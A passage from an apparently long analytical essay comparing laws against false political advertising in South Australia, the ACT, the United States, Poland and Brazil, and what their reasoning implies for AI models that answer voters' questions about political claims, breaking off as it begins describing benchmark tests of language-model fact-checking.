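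Challenged claims in that example are still false more often than claims in general, 20% of the time compared with 5%. But a model should treat a challenge as a reason to check the evidence, and should not let the challenge itself count even slightly against the claim. The 20% figure depends on who is challenging the claim and why, which the model usually cannot know. If challenges did count, a campaign could also exploit this by having its volunteers question everything the other side said.

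When a user objects to a model's answer about a political claim, the model should check whether the objection contains new information. "Are you sure? Everyone knows that's a lie" contains none. If the user links to a budget paper, the model should read it and change its answer if the document supports the user. The Electoral Commission of South Australia (ECSA) makes a similar distinction when it asks complainants for proof.

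ECSA's rule on who must supply that proof would work badly for a model, though. A rival party has researchers and a motive to find documents, whereas a voter who has just seen an advertisement may have only a vague suspicion. A model that answered "you have not shown that this is false" would not help that voter. If it can search, it should look for the evidence itself, as the ACT's staff did with Castley's words. It can also check, as New Zealand does, whether the advertiser has offered any support for the claim. A lack of support would not prove the claim false, but a voter would want to know about it.

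Suppose a voter asks about a party's claim that 80% of nurses in its survey want to quit. The model searches and finds no published survey, no description of the method and no independent figures. It could answer that the party has published no evidence for the figure, that the search found none elsewhere, and that the survey itself would settle the matter. That is still an abstention, but the voter learns more from it than from a bare "unverified". The model should not call the claim false, because the party may have a survey it hasn't published. Nor should it say only that nothing contradicts the claim.

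The value of such an answer depends on where the model looked. If a party claims to have opened a new hospital and no official or local source mentions one, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a hospital leaves plenty of records. Finding no record of a private meeting is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because most private meetings leave none. The model should tell the user what it searched and whether it would probably have found evidence there if the claim were true.

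A model can also express doubt in more ways than the Commissioner can. He must either find a breach or not, so he requests the same retraction whether the evidence leaves him 55% or 95% sure. A model can describe a claim as probably wrong and give the reasons for doubt. It should call a claim "false" without qualification only when good evidence contradicts it.

Models will also need to report accurately any rulings they come across on the claims they check. If a user asks whether the commissioner cleared an advertisement, the model should find out why the complaint failed. If the commissioner has published no reasons, the model should report only that he did not uphold the complaint. In the Black by-election, a model could have told voters that the Commissioner had found the claim about fees inaccurate and misleading, and that the word "lied" came from the government.

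## Why American courts struck these laws down and an Australian court did not

Washington State's law on false campaign statements was in most respects narrower than section 113. It covered only claims about candidates, and it required "clear and convincing evidence" that the advertiser knew a claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Section 113 covers factual claims on any election issue, applies regardless of what the advertiser knew, and lets the Commissioner act on the balance of probabilities. Yet Washington's highest court struck down the state's law in 2007, while section 113 survived a constitutional challenge in 1995 and is still in force.

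Judges in the two countries apply different tests. American courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict political speech because of its content. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Few laws pass this test. Australian judges ask whether the burden a law places on political communication is proportionate to a legitimate purpose, which gives parliaments much more room to regulate political speech.

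### The American cases

The Washington case began in 2002, when Marilou Rickert, a Green Party candidate for the state senate, told voters in a brochure that the sitting senator, Tim Sheldon, had "voted to close a facility for the developmentally challenged in his district". Sheldon had voted against the budget that included the closure, according to The Daily Herald's *Split Supreme Court protects campaign lies as free speech*. The state's Public Disclosure Commission found that the facility, a youth camp, was not for the developmentally challenged either. Rickert later said she meant that Sheldon had not argued hard enough to keep it open, The Spokesman-Review reported. The commission fined her $1,000, months after Sheldon had won with about 79% of the vote. The Washington Supreme Court sided with Rickert by five votes to four in *Rickert v. Public Disclosure Commission* (2007).

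Two federal appeals courts later reached the same result for other states' laws, the Eighth Circuit for Minnesota's in *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al* (2014) and the Sixth Circuit for Ohio's in *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al* (2016). Both courts discussed *United States v Alvarez* (2012), in which the US Supreme Court had protected a man who lied about winning a medal. Massachusetts's highest court struck down that state's law in *Commonwealth v Lucas* (2015), and another federal appeals court ruled against North Carolina's in *Grimmett v Freeman* (2023).

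| Case | Claim at issue | What the law banned | Main ground of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickert* | A senator voted to close a facility for the developmentally challenged | Knowing or reckless falsehoods about a candidate, if material | The law covered falsehoods that were not defamatory, and exempted candidates' claims about themselves |
| *Alvarez* | The speaker held the Medal of Honor | False claims to military decorations | Falsity alone does not remove protection from speech |
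| *281 Care Committee* | Arguments that two groups planned to make against school-funding ballot measures | Knowing or reckless falsehoods about the effect of a ballot measure | The law was unnecessary, both too broad and too narrow, and more restrictive than counter-speech |
| *Lucas* | A legislator wanted public money to pay defence lawyers like himself to help sex offenders | Knowing falsehoods about candidates or ballot measures | The state constitution protected the speech, and counter-speech was the remedy |
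| *Susan B. Anthony List* | A congressman voted for "taxpayer-funded abortion" | Knowing or reckless falsehoods about a candidate | The law covered trivial falsehoods and had a damaging complaint process |
| *Grimmett* | A prosecutor left 1,500 rape kits untested | Knowing or reckless "derogatory reports" about a candidate | The law was probably invalid, because it could cover true statements and singled out criticism of candidates |

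When the Ohio case reached the Supreme Court in 2014, the Court ruled 9–0 that the challengers could sue without waiting for a prosecution (SCOTUSblog, *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, 2014). It did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

The lower courts also disagreed about whether the state's interest in fair elections was compelling. The Sixth Circuit accepted that Ohio's interest was compelling and objected only to how the state pursued it. Washington's judges denied that the interest was compelling in this context, and the Eighth Circuit left the question open. The judgments rest on four arguments, some much stronger than others.

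### Who should decide political truth

In *SBA List v Ohio Election 2014*, the trial court's decision in the Ohio case, Judge Timothy Black wrote that Americans do not want the government "deciding what is political truth", for fear that it might persecute its critics. He thought voters should decide instead.

The lead opinion in *Rickert* gives the fullest version of this argument. A ban on false political statements assumes that the state may determine what is true in politics. But political speech mixes fact with opinion, and the judges thought it naive to expect officials to separate the two correctly and consistently. Officials also have their own interests. Washington's governor appointed the commission's members, so a governor running for re-election could have had appointees decide whether to punish the other side's advertisements.

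The lead opinion in *Alvarez* argued that if a government may punish lies about medals, it may also compile a list of other subjects on which lies are punishable, with no clear limit. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, feared that officials would selectively prosecute unpopular speakers.

But American courts already decide whether political claims are true when a politician sues for defamation. The *Rickert* judges accepted this and noted that Sheldon could have sued if the brochure had damaged his reputation. Their objection therefore cannot be to all official decisions about truth.

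Chief Justice Gerry Alexander made this point in *Rickert*. He cast the fifth vote against the law only because it covered non-defamatory statements, and he wrote that his colleagues went "too far" in rejecting all government penalties for political speech. The four dissenters would have upheld the law, so five of the nine judges rejected the lead opinion's broadest claim, which people often quote as the court's view. Justice Barbara Madsen, dissenting, called the decision "an invitation to lie with impunity". She relied on older Supreme Court statements that deliberate lies have no constitutional protection, but *Alvarez* has since weakened those statements.

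The Ohio claim shows the danger better than Rickert's brochure, which described a senator's budget vote that a commission could check in the public record. In Ohio, the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. His vote was also on record, but whether the law funded abortion depended on a disputed reading of how its insurance subsidies worked. An official who ruled on that would have been taking a side in the campaign's main argument about the law.

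### A process that punishes before any finding

Ohio's own attorney general criticized the state's procedure. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Ohio Attorney General Michael DeWine*, DeWine (2014) told the Supreme Court how the law worked in practice, while other lawyers in his office continued to defend it. A panel deciding whether there was probable cause did not have to hear evidence and could meet without the accused speaker. The hearings were public, and the rules required the state to notify the media. Many voters took a finding of probable cause as the state's final word, and newspapers often reported it as a finding that someone had "lied".

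The Driehaus complaint followed this pattern. The panel found probable cause against the Susan B. Anthony List shortly before the 2010 election. Driehaus lost his seat and then withdrew the complaint, so the full commission never ruled on whether the accusation was false. DeWine thought some complainants intended this from the start. The commission found 90 violations between 2001 and 2010, but dismissed 260 complaints that lacked even probable cause. In each dismissed case, the speaker had risked having to mount a defence during a campaign.

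Minnesota gave the first decision to an administrative judge, who could dismiss weak complaints early, but the Eighth Circuit did not consider this enough protection. It described a complaint about 17 statements in leaflets opposing a $25.6 million bond for a new school. The judge dismissed 14 of them at the start, and a panel dismissed the other three after a month-long hearing process. One of the three was a campaigner's claim that an architecture firm had offered him a "bribe" of free baseball tickets. The law covered only speakers who knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true, but this did not spare the campaigners the process, because an opponent only has to allege knowledge or recklessness to start it.

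This argument is persuasive about Ohio, where an official who knew the system described the abuse, but weaker about Minnesota. The Eighth Circuit conceded that Ohio's experience might not match Minnesota's, but still relied on the potential for abuse. When Minnesota argued from common sense that lies change votes, however, the court dismissed this as conjecture. It treated the two claims differently because strict scrutiny requires the state to justify the law and does not require opponents to prove it harmful. As a result, the court never found that complaints under Minnesota's law did more damage than the lies they were meant to stop.

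A better procedure could also remove much of the problem. The Sixth Circuit noted that an earlier version of Ohio's law, which it had largely upheld in 1991, produced no public finding until the investigation was complete. South Australia's Commissioner likewise decides a complaint once, after inviting the advertiser to respond. A party can still announce that it has complained, but it has no preliminary official finding to publicize.

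### Laws that are too broad and too narrow

Ohio's law covered even trivial falsehoods. The Sixth Circuit observed that a lie about a candidate's shoe size was as punishable as one about an important vote. The law also applied to anyone who distributed a false statement, including the company that was supposed to put up the Susan B. Anthony List's billboard. Section 113 has a materiality threshold, so it avoids the first fault, but it partly shares the second because it covers anyone who "permits" publication.

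Limiting Ohio's law to material falsehoods would not have saved it. Washington's law had that limit and was still struck down, partly because it exempted what candidates said about themselves. An opponent could be punished for lying about a candidate's record even though the candidate was free to lie about it. Minnesota's law had a similar gap because it exempted the news media. The Eighth Circuit gave the example of a newspaper that prints the same falsehood on the same day as an editorial and as a paid advertisement, where only the advertiser could be prosecuted.

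Legislators add exemptions to protect speech, and judges then cite the exemptions as evidence that the state does not take its own purpose seriously. That inference is fair for Washington's exemption, because voters are no less deceived when candidates lie about themselves. It is much less fair for the press exemption, because a state can reasonably want honest advertisements and also want to keep officials out of newsrooms, as South Australia does by leaving newspaper articles outside section 113.

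### Whether a reply is enough

The courts' last argument is that the target of a lie can answer it. Under strict scrutiny, a state cannot restrict speech if a less restrictive method would work as well. A reply restricts nobody's speech, so the state must show that replies are not enough. The lead opinion in *Alvarez* said the remedy for false speech is "speech that is true", and *Lucas* adopted the same answer from *Rickert*.

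The Washington Supreme Court pointed out that Sheldon and his supporters had replied with the truth and that he had won easily. But Sheldon, an incumbent who took 79% of the vote, would probably have won without replying, so his win is weak evidence of how well replies work in close elections. Minnesota's lawyers argued that a reply may come too late to counter messages sent to selected voters in the last days of a campaign. The trial judge in the Minnesota case added that a group with little money may go unheard when a rich opponent misrepresents it.

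The Eighth Circuit answered that the statute had the same weakness, because a complaint filed in the last days would not lead to a ruling before the vote either. That is a good reply to Minnesota, but it is less convincing against a system like Poland's, where a court must rule within 24 hours. It also does not account for the chance that a penalty after the election might discourage lies before the next one.

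In *Alvarez*, Breyer accepted that a political lie is more likely than other lies to change what people do, since they may vote because of it. But he thought prosecuting lies was also more dangerous in politics, because a prosecution can change the result of an election too.

### The same tests applied to deepfakes

Since 2024, American courts have applied this reasoning to laws on election deepfakes, realistic AI-generated imitations of people's voices or images. Most states that regulate them require a disclosure label. California's AB 2839 went further by prohibiting people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated election content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v Bonta*. On 2 October 2024, a federal judge treated the law as a restriction based on content and blocked its enforcement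 with a preliminary injunction.

A court struck down a second California law, AB 2655, in August 2025 for a different reason, according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*. The court held that the law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects online platforms from civil liability for what their users post. The ruling limits what a state can require of platforms but does not decide whether a state may punish the person who makes a deepfake.

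Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, even labelled ones, if the person circulating them intends to harm the candidate or influence the election. According to WashU Law's survey, which lists state laws taking effect as late as March 2026, the ban is being challenged on First Amendment grounds.

A ban on deepfakes is usually easier to apply than a general ban on false claims, because it is much simpler to determine whether a candidate really spoke the words in a recording than whether a policy will raise taxes. But a parody can use a fake recording without deceiving anyone, so a court still has to consider what viewers would believe.

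These laws have gaps too. A 2025 law-review article, *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising*, gives two examples. Michigan's law applies only in the 90 days before an election, so it would not have covered a fake image of Donald Trump embracing the health official Anthony Fauci, which Ron DeSantis's campaign shared well before the 2024 primaries. Laws in several states cover only deepfakes that harm a candidate, so they would miss the fake images of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump, which were meant to help him.

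The article concludes that these laws would probably fail strict scrutiny. It recommends rules on the manner of speech, such as labelling requirements, because courts apply a milder test to rules that do not depend on content. A rule limited to depictions of candidates may not qualify for that test. The Sixth Circuit treated Ohio's law as based on content because it singled out speech about candidates during an election.

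### Why section 113 survived

Australia's constitution has no equivalent of the First Amendment. But in 1992, seven years after South Australia passed section 113, the High Court held that the constitution's provisions for representative government imply a freedom of political communication, which limits laws that burden political speech. Labor's state secretary relied on this implied freedom when he appealed against his conviction over the school-closures advertisement.

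In *Cameron v Becker* (1995), all three judges of the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument. Justice Olsson called section 113 "manifestly proportionate" to the aim of keeping factual claims in electoral advertisements accurate. Justice Lander accepted that the section interfered with political discussion, but only for a small class of people in narrow circumstances. He thought section 113 would pass all the tests that High Court judges had proposed for such laws.

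The Australian court reasoned that the implied freedom exists to let electors make an informed choice, so a law that keeps advertisers from misleading them serves the same purpose. In *Rickert*, by contrast, the lead opinion treated the state's attempt to protect voters as the danger. Australian judges had expressed their view long before 1992. Justice Isaacs wrote in *Smith v Oldham* (1912) that Parliament could guard voters against fraudulent misrepresentation.

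The High Court has since settled on a test with three questions:

1. Does the law burden communication about government or politics?
2. Is its purpose compatible with representative government?
3. Is the law proportionate to that purpose? Judges ask whether it is suitable, meaning rationally connected to the purpose; necessary, meaning that no obvious and practicable alternative would achieve the purpose with less restriction; and adequate in its balance between benefit and burden.

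Section 113 clearly burdens political communication, and its purpose is legitimate. It is also suitable, because fewer people see a false advertisement once it is withdrawn. The necessity test is the closest to the American requirement that a law use the least restrictive method, but an alternative counts against an Australian law only if it is obvious and achieves the same purpose. Counter-speech probably would not achieve the same purpose, because a reply does not reach everyone who saw the original claim. A judge who believed that replies usually worked could disagree.

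### Doubts that remain

A state court decided *Cameron* before the present test existed, and the decision does not bind the High Court. The weakest part of section 113 is its treatment of publishers. Even with the defence for people who had no say in the content, a cautious television station might refuse a political advertisement it could not check. The constitutional lawyer George Williams has proposed limiting liability to whoever puts forward the point of view. Parliament could do that and still let courts order publishers to withdraw an advertisement, so a judge might well see this as an obvious alternative.

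The breadth of the word "inaccurate", which Pender discusses, raises another doubt, though the section's other requirements largely answer it.

Ng recommends that truth-in-political-advertising laws apply at all times, because parties also try to persuade voters between elections. A challenger to such a law could argue that one confined to the campaign would burden less speech and still cover the weeks when false claims do most harm. The government would then have to justify the extra coverage.

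### Evidence of a chilling effect

American judges assumed that these laws would have a chilling effect, meaning that people would hold back lawful speech for fear of a complaint or penalty. Ng's interviews provide some evidence against this, because the participants from South Australia and the ACT all said their laws had no such effect. Ng suggests that this may be because the laws cover only statements of fact.

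Most of the interviewees were politicians, party officials or electoral commissioners, who know how campaigns work but are among the people least likely to be silenced. Ng also found that South Australian party directors work with the premier and lawyers to check the wording of every advertisement, which a major party can afford to do. A residents' group opposing a new road might instead omit from its leaflet a claim that it believes but cannot prove, and interviews with party directors would be unlikely to reveal that.

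Even the unanimous answer is hard to interpret. Andrew Braddock, a Greens member of the ACT's parliament, thought parties made fewer wild statements in 2024 than in earlier campaigns. If the law caused this, it did deter some speech, as its supporters intended. The evidence does not show whether parties dropped only false claims or some true ones too. Party officials in the ACT told Ng that they had not changed how they checked advertisements, which suggests that the law may have had little effect on either.

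The American evidence of self-censorship is no better. DeWine showed that many speakers faced complaints that came to nothing, but he could not count the people who stayed silent. The Minnesota groups said they had held back, and the court accepted this as reasonable without measuring how common it was. Researchers could learn more by asking small parties, independents, campaign groups and publishers which lines they had removed from their advertisements and why.

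### What carries over to a private company's model

The First Amendment and Australia's implied freedom of political communication restrain governments. They do not prevent a private company from building a language model that labels political claims false for voters, or a newspaper from printing the same judgments. But if a government told the company which political claims its model must reject, the objection in *Rickert* would apply in full, because officials would be deciding political truth through the model.

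The reasons behind the objection apply to AI systems better than the legal rule does. Washington's judges worried about one body issuing verdicts on everyone's politics. If most voters who want a claim checked ask one of a few models, one model's mistake could reach a very large number of people in much the same form. Newspapers make mistakes too, but their readers are more likely to come across a rival paper that disagrees. The company that makes the model may also have a stake in the answer, as when the model assesses a candidate's claims about AI regulation. The model is then in a position rather like that of the governor's appointees, who might have had to judge the governor's opponents.

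The comparison is limited because a user can ask a second model or open the original document, whereas Rickert could not choose a different commission. A model can make its answer easier to check by giving the evidence and describing any serious dispute about it. On the Driehaus claim, it could confirm that Driehaus voted for the law and then explain the disagreement over what the law funded. That would leave the contested part to the voter, as Judge Black wanted, while still checking the part that can be checked.

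The argument that the process itself punishes speakers mostly does not apply to AI models, because a model's answer does not subject the speaker to a hearing, a fine or legal bills. But DeWine's point about preliminary findings is still relevant. A campaign can post a screenshot in which a model rates a rival's claim "probably false", and many people will read it as "false". The risk grows if a platform uses a model's verdict to block an advertisement in the last days of a campaign, because a later correction cannot restore the lost time. A platform that does this has created something closer to Ohio's process and needs a quick way to correct mistakes.

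The argument for counter-speech, the remedy American judges prefer, supports letting models answer, because an accurate answer adds to the debate without removing the original claim. It could also reach a voter on the night before an election, when Minnesota's lawyers feared that a reply would come too late. But it would help only voters who ask, and a voter who already believes a leaflet has little reason to ask about it.

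## Remedies: withdrawal, retraction, fines and annulled elections

American judges saw laws against false campaign claims mainly as a way of punishing speakers. Section 113 allows punishment, but the Commissioner usually responds to a breach with a letter requesting a withdrawal or retraction, and the advertiser nearly always complies. The harsher remedies have rarely been used.

| Remedy | Who decides | Recorded use in South Australia |
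|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or retraction on request | The Commissioner | At least 27 requests between 1997 and a 2019 count; another 20 at the 2022 election |
| Order to withdraw or retract | Supreme Court | None by 2019 |
| Fine of up to A$5,000 for a person or A$25,000 for a corporate body | Criminal courts | Convictions on both sides of politics in the 1990s, then no prosecutions until that of a council candidate in 2018 |
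| Annulled election | Court of Disputed Returns | None since the law began in 1985 |

Alan Renwick and Michela Palese made the 2019 count. The 2022 figure comes from ECSA and most of the rest from Ng.

### Requests and retractions

A withdrawal stops more people from seeing a claim, and a retraction might reach those who have already seen it. Ng repeats a finding that the Commissioner "almost always" seeks both, but ECSA's figures for 2022 suggest otherwise. They give one outcome per complaint, and more complaints ended in a halt to publication than in a retraction.

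When the Commissioner wants a retraction, he writes the text himself and sends it to whoever authorised the advertisement, which prevents a party from turning its retraction into a fresh attack. The retraction normally has to appear where the claim did, so a claim posted on Facebook has to be retracted on the same Facebook account. If a party delivers 30,000 flyers on the eve of polling day, there is no time to print and deliver as many retractions, and the Commissioner has to accept a substitute such as a newspaper notice or a media release. InDaily reported that in 2018 Labor used social media to retract its flyer about a secret GST plan, so some people who got the flyer in their letterbox presumably never saw the retraction.

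The Australian Capital Territory had a worse mismatch in 2024. Nick Tyrrell, president of the Canberra Liberals, complained to Ng that a Labor advertisement had run in prime time during the Australian Football League's grand final, while the retraction appeared only on social media. Even a retraction in the same medium can miss the original audience. Sam Hooper, the Liberal volunteer who helped draft complaints, pointed out that a party can retract a prime-time radio advertisement at 11.59 pm, or post a retraction online and bury it under newer posts.

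Dictated wording can also give voters an incomplete account. In the 2024 Dunstan by-election, the Liberals withdrew their claim about a "GP patient tax" and stated that Labor had "not introduced a new GP patient tax". That statement was correct, but the claim had grown out of a real dispute, which Shteyman describes in *Libs withdraw election ad after 'unusual' intervention*. A new legal interpretation had made doctors in large clinics liable to payroll tax, and critics blamed the government for not stopping it. A voter who read only the retraction might have concluded that the Liberals had invented the whole issue.

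Parties generally do as the Commissioner asks. Ng's interviewees recalled one refusal, which they considered unprecedented. The party had based it on detailed advice from a senior barrister. (Ng does not say whether this was the Liberals' refusal in 2018 to retract the $302 energy claim.) Parties seem to comply mainly to avoid bad publicity. Jay Weatherill, the former premier, told Ng that a party can lose a day of a four-week campaign to an adverse finding, because it will be a major story that night. One party said it had pulped material worth hundreds of thousands of dollars over a single word or sentence because it feared such a finding.

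Parties that comply with requests may still go on making false claims. In 2024 the Commissioner ruled against the South Australian Liberals in March over the patient tax, and twice within a week in November over a supposed "lettuce tax" and a claim that state fees had risen by 30%. The list comes from a press release by the Premier of South Australia (2024), a Labor politician with an interest in publicising it, but the Commissioner made the rulings. If publicity were a strong deterrent, the same party would probably not have breached the law three times in nine months. Tyrrell made a similar point about Labor in Canberra. He thought a party might gain more from running a misleading advertisement than it would lose by retracting it.

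### Court orders and fines

If an advertiser refuses, the next step is a Supreme Court order. ECSA has called this impractical in the last week of a campaign because a federal blackout bans election advertising on radio and television from the end of the Wednesday before polling day. An advertiser who ran a false television advertisement that Wednesday could not lawfully broadcast a retraction on the Thursday, even if a court ordered it.

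An order to stop publication, by contrast, may be too strong a remedy. A federal committee noted in 1984 that an injunction in the final week of a campaign is effectively a final remedy. An election advertisement is worthless once the polls close, so an advertiser who later proves the claim true gains nothing. The ACT gives advertisers a milder incentive to cooperate. According to the ACT Electoral Commission, a court that convicts someone of misleading advertising must consider how that person responded to the commissioner's request.

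Fines have deterred few people, and one person prosecuted in South Australia called the fine great value for money, given the free publicity. After the 2014 election, ECSA said it was reluctant to prosecute because a case could take a long time, cost far more than the maximum fine and have no effect on the result. David Gully, the former deputy commissioner, told Ng that without prosecutions, campaigners may come to see the commission as a "toothless tiger".

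Reformers have suggested larger penalties. The Australia Institute proposes withdrawing public funding from parties and candidates who authorise misleading advertisements. Pender suggests setting the fine as a percentage of turnover, so that it hurts a large party without ruining a small one. At 1%, a party with a turnover of A$10 million would pay A$100,000 and an independent with A$50,000 would pay A$500. Pender also warns that harsher penalties make a law harder to defend under the constitution. Larger penalties would not solve ECSA's timing problem, because a court would still impose them long after the vote.

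South Australian parties may already face a penalty that no court has to impose. A former party official told Ng that the cost of issuing retractions, especially by mail, counts towards a party's legal limit on campaign spending. A party near its limit would then have to cut some of its advertising to issue a retraction.

### Annulled elections

The Court of Disputed Returns can annul an election if misleading advertising probably affected the result. A breach of section 113 alone is not enough, as the court confirmed in *Featherston v Tully*. Proving an effect is hard because nobody knows how many people changed their vote because of one leaflet. British law does not require such proof, and Phil Woolas lost his seat without it.

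John Rau, a former South Australian attorney-general, told Ng that a court might weigh the winning margin against the seriousness of the lie, instead of counting the votes it changed. A candidate who lost by one vote would have to prove much less than one who lost by 10,000. A false accusation of murder would justify a new election more readily than a false claim about bus fares.

A court annulled one South Australian election partly because of an advertisement, six years before section 113 existed. In 1979, in the Adelaide seat now called Dunstan, an Italian-language advertisement described the Liberal candidate as "your Member of Parliament" although he had not been elected. In *Crafter v Webster*, Justice Mitchell held that the phrase defamed his Labor rival and amounted to undue influence on voters. Because the margin was narrow and officials had also broken rules on marking ballots in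 private, she concluded that the result had probably been affected and annulled it. Many of the claims that the Commissioner has since dealt with by letter were more serious. The constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey has warned that many results would become uncertain if false advertising were enough to overturn them, and this case suggests she is right.

### How long a ruling takes

Since enforcement relies mostly on requests, their value depends on how soon they arrive. ECSA's policy is to resolve most complaints within five business days, about a quarter of a four-week campaign. In 2018 it did so for 85% of complaints, short of its 90% goal. That figure covers all complaints, including those about the size of signs, and ECSA noted that complaints about misleading advertising were especially likely to take longer.

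In 2022 ECSA missed the target in most cases. Complaints had multiplied, and advertisers had begun to dispute the Commissioner's requests more often. Some exchanged several letters with ECSA over the text of a retraction or where to publish it, which delayed publication by several days. The Commissioner's control over the wording can therefore leave a claim uncorrected for longer, because it gives the advertiser something to dispute.

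Sometimes a party does not reply at all. Before the Dunstan by-election, ECSA resorted to posting on X to ask the Liberals to get in touch. The Labor premier, Peter Malinauskas, assumed that the Liberals had not been responding, while their leader, David Speirs, said the party was "pretty easy to get in touch with". Malinauskas had himself retracted a claim about secret health cuts on 6 July 2021, seven weeks after he posted it, although the Commissioner had no election campaign to handle at the time.

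In the ACT, the complaint about the altered Leanne Castley quotation arrived late on 1 October 2024. The commissioner ruled on 17 October, and Labor published its retraction the next morning, one day before polling day. Early voting had been open since 8 October, according to the ACT Legislative Assembly, so many people had voted before the correction appeared. Besides checking the quotation, the ACT Electoral Commission had to write to Labor, wait for a reply, and then ask which platforms and media outlets had carried the advertisement.

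Three and a half weeks before the vote, Independents for Canberra complained about Labor's advertisement on Liberal governments and independents. The party learned only a day or two before polling day that it had lost. It disagreed with the decision but had no time to dispute it. The ACT Electoral Commission's *Frequently asked questions* tells people not to expect a decision on every complaint before polling day ends.

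### Poland's 24-hour courts

Poland has had a fast procedure for untrue campaign material since 1998. Each court has 24 hours to rule, and the loser has 24 hours to appeal, so a dispute can end within three days. No further appeal is possible in Poland. A court can order a payment to charity of up to 100,000 złoty. *Summary judicial proceedings as a measure for electoral disinformation* reports that people have used the procedure successfully against online and offline material.

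The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, later ruled against two of these rapid decisions. In the first case, *Kwiecień v. Poland* (2007), Leszek Kwiecień had written an open letter criticising a local official who was standing in the 1998 local elections. The Strasbourg judges accepted that quick rulings serve fair elections, but said that speed must not deprive defendants of procedural safeguards. They found that Poland had violated Kwiecień's freedom of expression. The Polish courts had treated all his criticisms as false statements of fact without asking whether some were value judgments.

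The second case concerned Zenon Brzeziński, a local candidate who published a booklet criticising local politicians during the 2006 campaign. A Polish court banned further distribution and ordered him to publish a correction and apology on the front pages of two local newspapers and to pay a charity. In 2019 the Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation of his freedom of expression (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Brzeziński v Poland*). According to ECHRCaseLaw's *Brzeziński v. Poland*, they thought his language stayed within "the limits of admissible exaggeration" and that the penalty could discourage people from joining political debate.

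Neither judgment condemned the 24-hour deadline itself. In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), the same court found no violation when Polish judges used the fast procedure against a journalist who had published untrue statements about a local election. The danger seems to be that a court with one day to rule may not take the time to decide whether a sentence is a factual claim or a rhetorical attack. Such a mistake can also take years to correct. Brzeziński lost in Poland within days and won in Strasbourg almost 13 years later.

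### Brazil's electoral courts

Brazil puts much of the pressure on platforms. Ten days before the presidential runoff of October 2022, its Superior Electoral Court adopted Resolution 23,714, which covered false or seriously distorted claims that threatened the integrity of the election. Once the court ordered a removal, a platform had two hours to comply, or one hour close to polling day, and then faced a fine of 100,000 to 150,000 reais for every hour of delay. The court's president could extend a ruling to identical posts elsewhere. The target of a false claim then doesn't have to complain about each copy, but any mistake in the original ruling applies to every copy as well.

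Brazil also has a better way to correct a false broadcast. A politician who wins a right of reply can receive airtime from the offender's own allocation. The correction then has a good chance of reaching the same audience, and the offender loses campaign airtime.

The most severe remedies take much longer. On polling day in 2018 Fernando Francischini, a candidate for the Paraná state legislature, claimed in a live Facebook broadcast that voting machines were rigged. He won a seat, and the Superior Electoral Court removed him in October 2021, three years into a four-year term. A 2024 rule allows judges to cancel the candidacy or the seat of a politician who uses deepfakes. In March, ahead of the October 2026 general election, the court extended its rules to AI systems by banning chatbots from recommending candidates.

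### Correcting a claim when the voter asks

The most common remedies leave the speaker free to keep campaigning. In Dunstan, the Liberals stayed on the ballot and could still attack Labor over payroll tax, while voters received a correction. During the 2022 South Australian campaign, ECSA reported one item to a social media platform, which attached a notice saying the item was inaccurate. A language model that answers a voter's question offers a similar correction, which requires neither the advertiser's cooperation nor agreement on the wording.

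A voter who asks an AI model about an ad can avoid most of the delay before a retraction. The football final was on 28 September 2024, and Labor's retraction came 20 days later. If Castley's original statement was available online, a model with a search tool could have shown it to a viewer that evening. It could also have supplied what the Dunstan retraction left out, by explaining that Labor had not introduced a patient tax but that there was a real dispute about payroll tax. In a retraction, however, the party itself admits the error, and its supporters may trust that admission more than a correction from a chatbot.

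Part of the delay, however, comes from giving the party a chance to respond. The ACT commission spent much of its 16 days writing to Labor and waiting for answers, a step that a model replying in seconds skips. Skipping it matters little for a quotation, which can be checked against the record whatever Labor says. It matters more for a figure based on unpublished research, such as the imagined survey of nurses, because only the party can supply the evidence.

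The Polish cases show why a model should separate fact from opinion even when it has to answer quickly. For example, calling a council "asleep at the wheel" is figurative criticism, and a model should not judge it as a literal claim.

An electoral commission has also had to withdraw a hasty accusation. Shortly before the 2022 federal election, the Australian Electoral Commission said that automated phone calls by Advance Australia, a conservative lobby group, had broken the law. The calls attacked David Pocock, an independent Senate candidate in the ACT. About six months later the commission reversed itself, as *Electoral commission backflips on Advance Australia election eve calls* in The Canberra Times reported. It had decided that the calls were not legally robocalls and so did not need to state who had authorised them. The dispute was about authorisation rather than truth, but an accusation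 of false advertising can also be made just before a vote and corrected long after it.

A model can change its next answer as soon as better evidence appears, rather than six months or 13 years later. But people who received the earlier answer will not see the new one unless they ask again. The company could offer to notify them, but it would have to keep a record of who had asked about which political claims, and many users would reasonably object. A model should therefore give the date of its evidence and make clear which findings are provisional. If a user had asked about the Advance Australia calls that May, the model could have said that the commission believed the calls broke the authorisation rules but had not finished investigating.

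## How accurately language models judge political claims

Researchers usually test how accurately language models judge political claims by giving them claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated and counting how often the verdicts match. Most models tested in 2025 did badly when they relied only on their training. Some did much better with web search, partly because they could look up the fact-checkers' answers.

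No one appears to have published a test of models on claims that a court, electoral commissioner or advertising regulator has ruled on. Fact-checkers' ratings are the nearest substitute for these rulings.

### Tests on PolitiFact's archive

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims, dating from 2007 to October 2024, from the archive of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact rates claims as true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or "pants on fire", which means false and ridiculous. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, and had to choose one of the six ratings or answer that it did not have enough information.

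The table shows the share of claims for which some of the models chose PolitiFact's exact rating. For the last column, the researchers also gave the model six summaries of PolitiFact articles, chosen for their similarity to the claim.

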